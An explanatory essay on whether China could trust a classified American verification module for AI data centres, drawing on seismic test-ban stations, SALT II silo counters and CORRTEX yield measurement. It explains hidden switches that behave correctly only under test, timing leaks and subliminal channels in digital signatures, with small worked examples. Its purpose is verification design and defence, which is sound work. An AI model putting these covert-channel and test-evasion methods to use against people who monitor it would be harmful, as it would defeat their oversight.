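# Convincing a rival state to trust classified AI verification designs

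## Why a secret design is hard for the inspected state to accept

Verification hardware produces evidence of whether a state is keeping an agreement. For an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), it would sit inside or beside the chips in large data centres. A government might develop this hardware in secret, so that potential cheats could not study it first, and then ask a rival to rely on it. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit how they train their most capable AI systems, and the United States offers China a sealed module to install in each large Chinese data centre. The makers promise that the module will report only whether China is keeping to the limits. Because the design is classified, Chinese engineers may plug the module in and observe its output, but they may not open it, read its software or see a circuit diagram. They can therefore test only its output and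 cannot carry out a design audit, which would examine how and why the makers built the module as they did.

Here the inspecting state is the United States, which wants the evidence, and the inspected state is China, whose data centres the module monitors. Governments have made similar requests for trust before, involving seismometers for a nuclear test ban, detectors for warheads, and ciphers designed by American intelligence. Those cases are the nearest thing to evidence of what a rival will accept instead of seeing the design.

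### What the hardware would do

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, according to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Neither the US nor China would slow down on the other's word, so each would want evidence of what the other's chips are doing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the matter, gives examples of what a state might have to prove. It might have to show that a set of chips is only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones, that the model in use is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. The inspected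 state would have to prove such things without revealing its training data, its customers' data or its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The sealed module could contain any of several technologies, none of which IFP judges mature. Meters on a data centre's power supply can help tell training from inference, because training tends to draw more power and in large coordinated peaks, though an operator could try to disguise one as the other. Circuits inside a chip can report properties of the code it is running, as current chips already do in a limited way. Amodo is working on recomputation, in which network taps copy the traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that a checker can rerun a small part of the work and see whether the results match. A trusted AI system might also read the inspected state's records, answer one agreed question and then have its memory wiped.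 With any of these, the module would take in a great deal of sensitive information and give out very little.

### Who supplies the device

In the example, the inspecting state supplies the module, so China has to consider what else an American device could do on the internal network of a Chinese data centre. It could spy without needing a suspicious connection. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a set of slides from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, describes a radiation detector that finishes counting sooner when the source is stronger, so the length of the measurement reveals something about the warhead. A module could leak information in the same way by sending its reports slightly early or late. At one bit per second, it could leak about four megabytes a year, which is far too little to steal the weights of a large model but more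 than enough for a description of a training method. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes.

Besides spying, the module might contain a remote off-switch that would let Washington halt Chinese data centres in a crisis. It might also report a breach that never happened, and China could only deny it, because it could not show how the module had reached its conclusion. A hidden function that lets a device's maker spy, falsify reports or disable equipment is called a backdoor. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about backdoors in 2025 over chips that had no inspection role. The concern arises even when no rival is involved. IFP recommends that the United States build its most verifiable data centre and its most secure one as separate facilities, because some verification mechanisms give attackers and insiders new ways in.

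If China, the inspected state, builds the module instead, its secrets get the best protection, but the inspecting state has to fear forged results. American weapons laboratories worked through this arrangement for warhead inspections, and *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) calls it "Host supply". The main fear is what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that makes the equipment work correctly during tests and give altered results in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had such a switch in their software, which cut emissions when it detected a test bench. Tolk says that performance testing will not find a hidden switch. For example, if the trigger is a particular 128-bit pattern in the incoming data, a tester who feeds the device a billion random inputs every second for a year has about one chance in 10<sup>22</sup> of hitting it.

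Arms control specialists call the two sets of checks that these fears require equipment authentication and equipment certification. In authentication, the inspecting state confirms that a device reports accurately and that nobody has altered it. In certification, the inspected state confirms that the device is safe to admit and will not leak its secrets. Kouzes and colleagues count as certification everything the host needs before it will let the system run in its facility, which can include checks for off-switches as well as leaks. The United States can authenticate the sealed module fairly easily, because it built the module and only has to check for later tampering, but China has no means of certifying it.

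"Authentication" does not always mean the same thing. Kouzes and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses the word for checks on the validity of data. A cryptographic check that data came from the right device, and that nobody changed them on the way, is better called message authentication. This check is useful and much easier to achieve, but a false reading from a rigged detector will still pass it.

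An agreement that binds both countries makes each of them both inspector and inspected. Installing the same classified American module in both countries' data centres would not help persuade China to accept it, though the offer sounds fair. China would have to rely on the module for evidence about American conduct, even though the United States supplied it and could have built in hidden switches to falsify that evidence. China would therefore have reason to fear spying in its own data centres and forged evidence from American ones.

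### Secret data and secret designs

Inspections have long had to cope with secrets, so China could not reasonably object to secrecy as such. Whether it could object depends on what is kept secret. A warhead inspector must not see the full radiation measurement, because it would reveal how the weapon is built. The usual remedy is an information barrier, hardware and procedures that turn the secret measurement into a simple result, such as yes or no, and let nothing else out. The barrier hides the data, but as Kouzes and colleagues describe it, the inspecting state still gets "complete knowledge of the data processing" that produces the result. Tolk's basic principles for such equipment likewise require that all source code be open to inspection and that the documentation cover every design feature.

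The same separation is possible for AI. The measured data are China's weights and training data, and a module could keep them secret from the United States even if engineers from both countries knew every line of its software. Classifying the module's design does not make those data more secure. If anything, it makes them less secure, because China can no longer check where they go.

The laboratories also wanted to keep secret how the inspecting state would carry out its checks. Before an inspection, that state has to work out how the host might fool the equipment, how likely the host is to try, and how much checking is enough. Kouzes and colleagues treat the answers as sensitive, and they think the host is deterred from cheating if it does not know every method in use. A state can keep these methods secret and still publish the device's full design.

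### Reasons for classifying a design, and Kerckhoffs's objection

The most obvious reason to classify the module anyway is to hide its weaknesses. IFP observes that any agreement that needs verification gives both sides a strong incentive to cheat, and that tampering with the equipment is one way to do it. A circuit diagram would save an attacker a good deal of work. Classification would also protect intelligence methods. If American agencies attack the module to improve it, the finished defences will give clues about which attacks those agencies can carry out, perhaps against Chinese systems in use today. A third reason is to protect the military's anti-tamper techniques, which are used in the electronics of weapons that the United States exports or might lose in battle. If the module used those techniques, disclosing its design would help people take apart missiles. These last two reasons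 don't depend on whether the module works, so they would still apply even if it were proven secure without secrecy.

The opposing view dates back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in France, published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Security should rest on the key, which is short and which users can change in minutes, and not on the design, which many people must know and which is slow and expensive to replace. Cryptographers now treat Kerckhoffs's principle as ordinary good practice, and the argument for developing AI security hardware in the open begins from it. The principle applies especially to the sealed module, because the United States would deliver many copies to its rival and leave them in buildings the rival controls, whereas an enemy might get hold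 of a cipher machine only through bad luck. The design would stay secret only until a Chinese laboratory opened a module without being caught.

The principle is weaker for physical tamper protection. A good cipher forces an attacker who knows everything except the key to search an impossibly large number of keys, and a metal box offers no comparable protection. For example, a module may be wrapped in a mesh of fine wires that erases its keys when a drill cuts a wire. An attacker who knows the layout can drill between the wires, while one who does not must ruin several modules to learn it and risk being noticed. Secrecy therefore delays an attacker. It also hides flaws that are hard to repair, because a flaw in the mesh is present in every unit and nobody can fix it remotely, as they could change a key. Some physical protections work more like keys, though a designer cannot build a whole enclosure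 from them. A seal with particles scattered randomly through it, photographed on the day an inspector fits it, is hard to copy even for someone who knows exactly how it was made, because no two seals have the same pattern.

This suggests that secrecy might be justified for the shell but not for the logic inside it. Even that division is uncomfortable for China, because a tamper-detecting shell needs sensors, power and a small controller of its own, which are also parts of a transmitter.

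### What the workarounds would have to prove

A government unwilling to publish a design can still try to win trust in other ways. Kouzes and colleagues list four things that authentication must establish, which are useful for judging these attempts. They say it must show that a system was designed to operate correctly, was assembled as designed, functions as designed, and contains no hidden features for passing false information. They wrote this list for an inspecting state, but a state that has to admit another's device can ask for the same assurances, and also that the device leak nothing.

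Partial disclosure means showing the rival some of the design, such as the specification or the outputs, and withholding the rest. Together with tests, it can help show that the module functions as designed. It does very little to rule out hidden features, because those would be in the withheld part. To satisfy China, the United States would have to prove that the withheld part cannot change the verdict or send anything out, whatever it contains. That might be possible for a component with no connection to the data or the outside world, but it is hard to see how to do it for the processor that reaches the verdict.

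Inspection by sampling, which laboratories use routinely, can find devices that differ from the design but not a backdoor in the design itself. The inspecting state picks devices at random, takes them away and compares them with a trusted "golden copy", often destroying them in the process. If a cheat has altered one device in ten, a sample of 20 will include at least one altered device about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). But any backdoor in the design would also be in the golden copy, so the comparison would not reveal it. Tolk adds that nobody may take a device away once it has measured something sensitive. A module that has spent a month on a data centre's network would presumably never leave the country.

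Third-party review gives the whole secret design to people outside the agency that made it, who report only their conclusions. China would then have to trust the reviewers instead of the designers. It would want to know whether they could recognise a backdoor that a skilled intelligence agency had tried to conceal, and whether they were free to examine everything and announce a bad result. Choosing the reviewers is also difficult, because the United States may not want to show the design to anyone China trusts enough to nominate. A favourable report would cover only the design that the reviewers read. Someone would still have to show that the modules arriving in China match that design, which brings back the problem of opening them.

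With post-hoc declassification, the government publishes the design after it has built the device or finished using it. When China must decide whether to trust the device, it has only a promise. It would need to be sure that the United States will publish the design, and that the published design is the true and complete one for the modules it received. The United States could partly address the second doubt if, on delivery, it gave China a cryptographic hash of the design files and let China store a few unused modules. The hash is a short fingerprint that no one can feasibly match with a different set of files. Years later, China could check the published files against the hash and the stored modules against the files. Expecting that check would make a designer more reluctant to add a backdoor, but the check would come too late to undo a theft of weights or a shutdown in a crisis. Kouzes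 and colleagues consider the initial design stage the most important time for authentication, because choices made then can make later checks straightforward or very difficult.

### The position in December 2026

No one has yet proposed such a module in negotiations. The two governments have only recently begun regular talks on AI. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, Beijing published a list of eight results, which China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces. The list includes a standing AI Dialogue, with the next exchange set for November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. None of the eight points concerns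 how either country would check the other's data centres. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (Reuters in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the promise would be extremely hard to verify. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access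 to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A Chinese official considering an American module would have both the agreement and the new restrictions in mind.

IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, and calls that count optimistic. Equipment is also a bottleneck. A single rack-scale AI system costs over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Some of the existing work is open. Amodo describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing where a government-funded red team, whose job is to attack the system, controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

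No government appears to have announced a classified programme to build verification hardware for AI chips, so the dilemma has yet to arise. The closest report, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026), covers secret safety measures that the administration was discussing with American companies, but nothing in it suggests a device for a rival to install. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs a public programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. But DARPA's *AI Forge* lists three research areas, interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which concern how AI models behave, not how to check another state's chips.

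IFP's proposals show how a design could become secret without anyone intending it. IFP calls for a DARPA programme to build working prototypes, modelled on Project Vela, through which the agency developed ways to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. The NSF would pay for the underlying science. A consortium of government and industry would build a fully verifiable data centre, and American intelligence agencies would red-team it for ways to evade the checks. Using the agencies is sensible, since IFP doubts that any mock competition could match a real rival's attacks. But their involvement is also the most likely reason the design would be classified, because agencies seldom publish their best attacks and the fixes would hint at what those attacks were.

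Red-teaming would not settle China's doubts either. IFP itself says that attacking a working system will probably fail to reveal a hardware backdoor and that evaluating the concept might do better, a point close to Tolk's warning about hidden switches. IFP recommends that American and Chinese officials use their new dialogue to begin discussing which verification technologies they would use and in what settings, but it leaves China out of the development work. In a footnote, it acknowledges that US government involvement could lower foreign confidence in the technology, and says that ideally other governments would take part in the research or at least be able to see it. It sets this concern aside because it thinks speed probably matters more than international buy-in. That may be right for a first prototype, but prototypes tend to fix the design, and the weapons laboratories' experience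 suggests that a rival's checks are easiest to provide for at the design stage.

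## Seismic stations for a nuclear test ban

American weapons laboratories first had to plan for a rival to check their equipment in the 1970s, when they designed earthquake detectors to run unattended on Soviet soil. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had driven nuclear testing underground, where seismic waves are the main sign of an explosion. Instruments thousands of kilometres away will detect a large test but may miss a small one, or one in a cavity that muffles it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) called for stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart to detect these tests, which in a country as large as the Soviet Union requires stations inside the border.

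The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a total test ban in 1977. According to *CTB Negotiations*, a British government draft paper, the Americans, with active British support, insisted on data from "National Seismic Stations" in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Each station would have a seismometer pressed against firm rock in a deep, narrow borehole. Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, did much of the thinking about how two hostile governments could both trust such a station. He had one advantage over anyone designing a module for AI data centres, because ground motion was not secret and neither side needed to hide the measurements from the other.

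### Why encryption was not enough

A station in Kazakhstan could send its readings to the United States by satellite, but the Soviet Union, as the inspected state, would control everything around the borehole and might replace the record of an explosion with one of a quiet period. The United States would need proof that the readings it received were the ones the instrument took. The station can provide this by adding an agreed pattern to each message and encrypting the whole. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of 48 bits of information followed by 16 zeros. If someone alters the encrypted message without knowing the key, the whole message decrypts to scrambled bits, which have a one in 65,536 chance of ending in 16 zeros.

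Soviet officials, however, could not read the messages leaving their territory, so they could not tell whether the messages described ground motion or, say, radio traffic from a nearby air base. If the Americans gave them the key, they could read the messages but also forge them. Simmons describes a compromise in which the host country receives each key just after the message has been sent. The host would then discover any theft of information too late to stop it, and Simmons thought this might be an unacceptable risk with long messages.

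Sandia chose to leave the data readable. The National Seismic Station divided its output into one-second blocks and sent each block unencrypted with an authentication word, a number calculated from the block and a secret key. Cryptographers now call this a message authentication code. The Soviet Union could read the data immediately, and the Americans, who held the same key, could recalculate the word and check whether it matched.

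A toy version shows why this stops forgery. Suppose a block contains two readings, 3 and 7, and the key is the numbers 17, 40 and 9. The station multiplies the 3 by 17 and the 7 by 40, adds 9, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The total is 51 + 280 + 9 = 340, which leaves 37, so the station sends "3, 7, 37". A Soviet engineer who wants to change the 7 to a 2 must also change the 37 to a 39, but has only a one in 101 chance of guessing that number without the key. This key is safe for only one block, because someone who collected a few blocks could solve for it. Real systems use longer words and functions that resist this attack.

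The shared key left two problems. First, the host could not check the authentication word itself. If the word were 32 bits long, the station would send about 350 kilobytes of unexplained numbers every day. Second, the Americans held the key, so they could invent a recording of an explosion and attach a valid word to it. The Soviet Union would call it a forgery, and no other country could tell who was lying.

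### Letting everyone check

Public-key cryptography, which academic researchers were publishing during this work, deals with both problems. The station signs its data with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that cannot be used to sign. The host can therefore check each message before it leaves the country. Designers of warhead monitoring have kept this order. In the system that Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe, the equipment signs its data and sends them to the host, which reviews them and passes them on.

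According to Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, the designers chose a signature scheme called RSA for the seismic stations. In a miniature version, the public key is the pair of numbers 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. To sign the reading 7, the station raises 7 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 28. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 28 to get 21,952 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7. To forge a reading of 2, someone without the private key would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Trial and error soon finds 18, but this method is hopeless when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

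The signature proves little if one government knows the private key. Anderson points out that a government could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it. The station therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. Whichever side built the station, the other would suspect hidden functions. Under several proposals, the builder would deliver a batch of devices and the other side would pick some to take apart. This is reasonable only if the builder does not mind the rival seeing the design.

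Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, went further by chaining two or more authenticators together. Each government supplies one and has to trust only its own. The United States could not fabricate an explosion without the Soviet authenticator, and the Soviet Union could not erase the record of one without the American authenticator. Everyone can read all the data, and other countries can check that the data are genuine. Simmons concluded that, after nearly two decades of work, a complete technical solution was available.

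Simmons assumes at the outset that a suitable measuring system exists and that anyone who cheats will do so by manipulating the data it produces. The solution is complete only under these assumptions. Simmons had solved message authentication but set equipment authentication aside, so both authenticators would sign the readings of a rigged seismometer.

### Hidden bits in a valid signature

Simmons had already found a problem with the authenticators themselves. The host checks a signature by confirming that it matches the expected message. But the station could secretly hold two private keys whose signatures both pass the same public check. It could sign with one key to send a hidden 0 and with the other to send a hidden 1. Soviet engineers would check every signature and find nothing wrong. An American who knew both keys could sign the reading with each, see which signature had arrived and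 learn one bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, a covert channel hidden in messages that the host can read. In an earlier paper, *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, he had shown that detecting one can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

Some ordinary signature schemes can carry hidden messages without any extra keys. The scheme that Taher Elgamal proposed in the 1980s, for example, uses a fresh random number for each signature, so the same report has many valid signatures. A dishonest designer can replace the random number with a hidden message. In a small example, the private key is 6, and the public key consists of the prime 23, the base 5 and the number 8, which is the remainder when 5<sup>6</sup> is divided by 23. A pair of numbers (x, y) is a valid signature on the report "7" if 8<sup>x</sup> × x<sup>y</sup> leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23, as 5<sup>7</sup>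 does.

| Hidden number | Signature on the report "7" | Result of the public check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (10, 19) | 17, valid |
| 9 | (11, 13) | 17, valid |

To hide a 3, the station calculates 5<sup>3</sup> = 125, divides it by 23, and uses the remainder, 10, as x. It then solves for the y that makes the signature pass the check. An honest station that happened to pick 3 as its random number would send the same signature. But someone who knows the private key can recover the hidden number by dividing (7 − 6x) by y, in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 22. Ten different hidden numbers would work here, so each signature can carry a little over three bits. Simmons found that a full-size signature can hide as much information as the open message contains.

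This method requires the recipient to know the private key, so having the station generate its own keys after sealing would block it. That would not block another method Anderson describes, which works on the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a later American standard from the same family. The designer and the recipient agree beforehand on a place to look, such as bits 72 to 81 of the signature. The station tries random numbers until those ten bits match the message being sent, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The recipient can then read the bits from the signature without the private key.

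Anderson's remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. In the RSA example above, the only valid signature for the message 7 is 28. The host can confirm this without knowing anything about the chip, so in this case testing the output does show that the signature contains no hidden information.

Checking the signature doesn't show whether the rest of the message contains hidden information. A sensitive seismometer records far more detail than anyone can predict, and the last binary digit of each reading is mostly noise. A station that records vibrations up to 40 hertz has to take at least 80 readings a second. If it replaced the last digit of each reading with encrypted text, it could secretly send more than 800 kilobytes a day, all correctly signed. Soviet seismologists with their own instrument next to it would notice nothing, because two instruments never agree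 on the last digit. Rounding the readings would reduce the space for hidden text but might also lose the faint signals of small explosions.

A government that reads every bit a device sends can't conclude that the device is harmless unless it also knows how the device selects those bits, or the format leaves the device no choice. Engineers who propose sanitised output links for AI data centres are trying to remove that choice.

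### Counting missiles under SALT II

Simmons found the first of these channels in a real proposal, where it put the United States at risk. Simmons (1998) writes in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the US government was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Anderson gives the number of missiles as 100. Giant trucks would move the missiles around at random, sometimes carrying nothing, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit all 1,000 silos.

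In ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the German cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh retells the rest from a book chapter by Simmons. The defence contractor TRW, working with the National Security Agency (NSA), planned to put a sealed unit in every silo, with sensors to detect a missile, a transmitter and a self-destruct mechanism. When the Soviet Union sent a query, the unit would reply "missile" or "no missile" and add a cryptographic checksum. More than 100 "missile" replies would mean that the United States was cheating. The Soviet Union would build the cryptographic module inside the unit, because it needed signatures that the Americans could not forge. One reader of Schmeh's article, after a quick look at the chapter, thought the Americans had let the Soviets choose the algorithm partly in the hope of learning about Soviet cryptography.

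All the experts had approved the plan by the time it reached Sandia, which was to help with the hardware. Simmons realised that the Soviet module could hide extra bits in the checksum. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, and with that information the Soviet Union could have aimed at 100 silos instead of 1,000. The NSA replied that the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The government eventually dropped the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than to the flaw.

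This story depends almost entirely on Simmons's memory. Simmons wrote the chapter about twenty years later and based its illustrations on old notes that even their author could no longer understand. Schmeh could not work out from the chapter how the attack was supposed to work. Another of Schmeh's readers had good reason to doubt the background. SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979, did not cut the Minuteman force to 100, and the shell game that the Carter administration announced that year used a different missile, with 200 MXs spread among 4,600 shelters. The NSA's position may also have been reasonable, since Simmons says that the earliest channels could carry only a couple of bits. But the mathematics does not depend on the story. If Simmons remembered the approval correctly, specialists who knew exactly what the unit was supposed to send had judged it safe.

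### What the United States built and what Moscow accepted

The seismic stations got further than the missile counter. Sandia fielded the National Seismic Station in less than 18 months in the late 1970s. The authenticator was in the borehole near the seismometers, which would detect anyone digging towards it, and it destroyed its keys if someone tried to raise it. It changed keys automatically and held enough for several years. Two 2,000-litre propane tanks could power a typical station for about a year. Sandia later ran a Regional Seismic Test Network in the United States and Canada as a rehearsal for stations in the Soviet Union.

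It is less clear whether the authenticator's own design was secret. Bill Payne, an engineer who worked on it and later fell out bitterly with Sandia, wrote in a mailing list post, *Other Hagengruber fun with taxpayers' money* (1998), that the algorithm came from the NSA and was a bad one, and that a Sandia manager ordered the device into the field over the NSA's objections about classification. This account needs caution because Payne was writing partly from memory and blamed the laboratory for the loss of a job. If it is true, the NSA wanted to keep secret part of a device meant for a borehole in the rival's territory.

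Soviet negotiators accepted in principle ten stations on their territory. They then asked Britain to take ten as well, but Britain resisted. Agreeing to a number of stations is easier than agreeing to a particular sealed American device, and the talks stopped in 1980 without a treaty. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* names verification as the main obstacle. The Soviet Union therefore never had to accept Sandia's authenticator, and nobody knows whether Soviet engineers would have been satisfied with it. In 1989 Sandia was still building a successor, the Deployable Seismic Verification System.

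By 1987, Moscow had let American seismologists work with Soviet scientists at three seismic stations around its test site near Semipalatinsk. The stations were a joint project of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Between 1982 and 1990, the two governments also renegotiated the verification of two older testing treaties, which led to equipment for measuring test yields. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied those negotiations, argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring in order to keep testing. The failure of the 1970s talks therefore does not show that the monitoring equipment was inadequate.

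### Today's test-ban network

Governments agreed on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but its International Monitoring System is running, with stations in many countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The system could not rely on a key shared among so many members, because every government able to check the data could also have forged them. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations.

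Sandia National Laboratories' slides *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describe how the stations authenticate their data. A security token at each station generates the private and public keys. The station sends the public key to a certificate authority and signs its data as it transmits them. The International Data Centre in Vienna and the members' national centres can check the signatures, and the Vienna centre ignores data that fail the check when it detects events. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch. Remote commands also need a valid signature, so an outsider cannot secretly order a station to recalibrate.

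The stations sign their data with ECDSA, a published American standard closely related to DSA. Each signature uses a random number, which leaves room for the kind of hidden message Simmons warned about. In the most popular schemes, that message could be a couple of hundred bits long. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes an earlier treaty module that Sandia built on the original American standard. The danger is smaller here than it was in the missile silos because, under the treaty, the host countries own and operate the stations. A Russian or Chinese operator does not have to admit a sealed American box. It might still worry about the maker of the token, but it can choose where to put the station and what else to connect to it.

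Host ownership brings back the fear that the host will feed false data to a working signing device. To guard against this, analysts watch each station for sudden changes in its background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. An explosion sends waves in every direction, so a host that doctored one station's record would have to explain why stations in other countries had picked up something different. Signatures protect the data on the way to Vienna, but this comparison can also catch data that was false before it was signed. Payne therefore went too far in arguing that multiple redundant stations were the right idea all along and that authenticating the data from a single one was a mistake. A module inside a data centre could not be checked against other stations in this way, because a training run does not send out waves that they could record.

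## Inspection equipment handed over for examination

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each tested a nuclear device on its own territory while visitors from the other country measured the blast with their own equipment. In 1990 the two countries agreed on standing rules for such visits that let the host examine every component of the equipment before admitting it. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 set up similar checks on the cameras of foreign surveillance aircraft. Under both agreements, a state let a rival's instruments into places it normally kept closed, as China would have to do with the sealed module, but it could look inside the instruments first.

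### Measuring an explosion with a cable

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for years, though both said they would respect the limit. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, reports that the State Department thought these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site instead, using CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments).

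To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole beside the shaft that holds the bomb and lower a coaxial cable into it, to slightly below the bomb's depth. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, starting at the point nearest the bomb and moving up. A recorder on the surface sends an electrical pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds, and each pulse bounces back from the crushed end. The pulses travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so engineers can use each pulse's return time to calculate how much cable is left, to within about five centimetres. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, which shortens the cable more quickly.

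Lamb gives the formula that American scientists fitted to their own past tests:

R = 6.29 × W<sup>1/3</sup> × (t / W<sup>1/3</sup>)<sup>0.475</sup>

Here R is the distance the shock wave has travelled in metres, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock wave is 13.4 metres from the centre of a 75-kiloton explosion and 15.1 metres from the centre of a 150-kiloton one. Doubling the yield moves the shock wave by only 1.7 metres, so the inspectors must know very precisely where their cable is. Near the treaty limit, an error of one metre changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

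The formula's accuracy also depends on the rock. It works for the kinds of rock in which the United States had tested, mostly in Nevada, but sometimes fails even there. For one small explosion in loose sediment, it gave about 60 per cent of the true yield. An inspecting state therefore needs rock samples as well as a cable in the ground.

### What else the cable could pick up

A nuclear explosion also emits an electromagnetic pulse, which the cable and recorder tend to pick up. Lamb warns that detailed analysis of this pulse would reveal sensitive information about the weapon's design and performance. The inspectors would also be at the test site for about ten weeks while the host prepared the explosion. They would need to examine the outside of the canister holding the weapon, because a long canister can distort the shock wave and spoil the measurement. For some experimental weapons meant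 to direct the explosion's energy at a target, even the outside of the canister could reveal part of the design.

American engineers had designed the CORRTEX recorder not to measure sensitive features of the weapon, and Lamb suggested that the United States insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada. But the host would still have to trust the other side's recorder. The 1990 rules, a protocol printed with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974), addressed this by requiring every cable to the inspectors' recorder to pass through an "anti-intrusiveness device", which interrupted any signal unrelated to the yield. The host supplied these devices from types both states had approved. The inspectors installed them while the host watched, and either side could test them beforehand. Once everyone had left the area before the explosion, the host alone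 controlled when the devices operated.

Such a switch is practical because it has time to block the electromagnetic pulse and reconnect the cable before the measurement. The pulse reaches the surface within a few microseconds. For a 150-kiloton explosion, the part of the cable record that the formula uses begins about half a millisecond after the detonation and lasts about two milliseconds. The recorder still needs a signal marking the start of the explosion, so another jointly approved device, a trigger conditioner, turned the pulse into a plain timing signal that the host could also record.

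A host with a switch could also cut off the useful signal. The protocol prohibited this and provided for equipment in the inspectors' recording cabin that showed how long any interruption had lasted. The arrangement is an early form of information barrier, unusual in that the state with the secret owned and operated it.

### The two tests of 1988

The US and Soviet governments did not trust each other at first. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), Wade, formerly the most senior weapons official at the US Department of Energy, recalls that neither side wanted the other at its test site. When the first Soviet delegation landed in Las Vegas in January 1988, its leader, Igor Palenykh, told the press in effect that the visitors did not trust the United States or believe the measurements could work.

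At the Moscow summit at the end of May, the two governments signed an agreement on a Joint Verification Experiment, 105 pages long with its annex. Each country would explode one of its own devices at its own test site, with a yield near the limit, and both would measure it. The Soviet Union had originally suggested that each country explode its device at the other's site. The visitors would then have known roughly what yield to expect from their device's design and could have checked their instruments against it. Under the final plan the visitors had no independent figure, so the two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own shaft as the true yield and compare the other methods with it.

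The American cable at Semipalatinsk needed a very straight hole. According to Wade, Soviet officials said their drillers could not make one, and the Americans did not believe them until they inspected the drillers' work. The Americans then offered to drill the hole themselves. Wade expected this to end the project, because it meant admitting an American drilling crew to a Soviet nuclear test site, but the Soviets agreed. About five C-5 transport aircraft carried the rig and supplies, stopping in Helsinki to pick up Soviet pilots and navigators. Wade, speaking 16 years later, put the cost at around $12 million.

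The Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August. Lamb, relying on press reports, writes that its designers expected a yield of about 140 kilotons and that data from the American seismic network were consistent with this. One American cable measurement was slightly above 150 kilotons and another slightly above 160. If the true yield was 140 and the cable method, CORRTEX, was as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to check the yield by radiochemistry, which calculates it from the products of the nuclear reactions. CORRTEX may have been less accurate than its advocates said, or Kearsarge may have been larger than planned.

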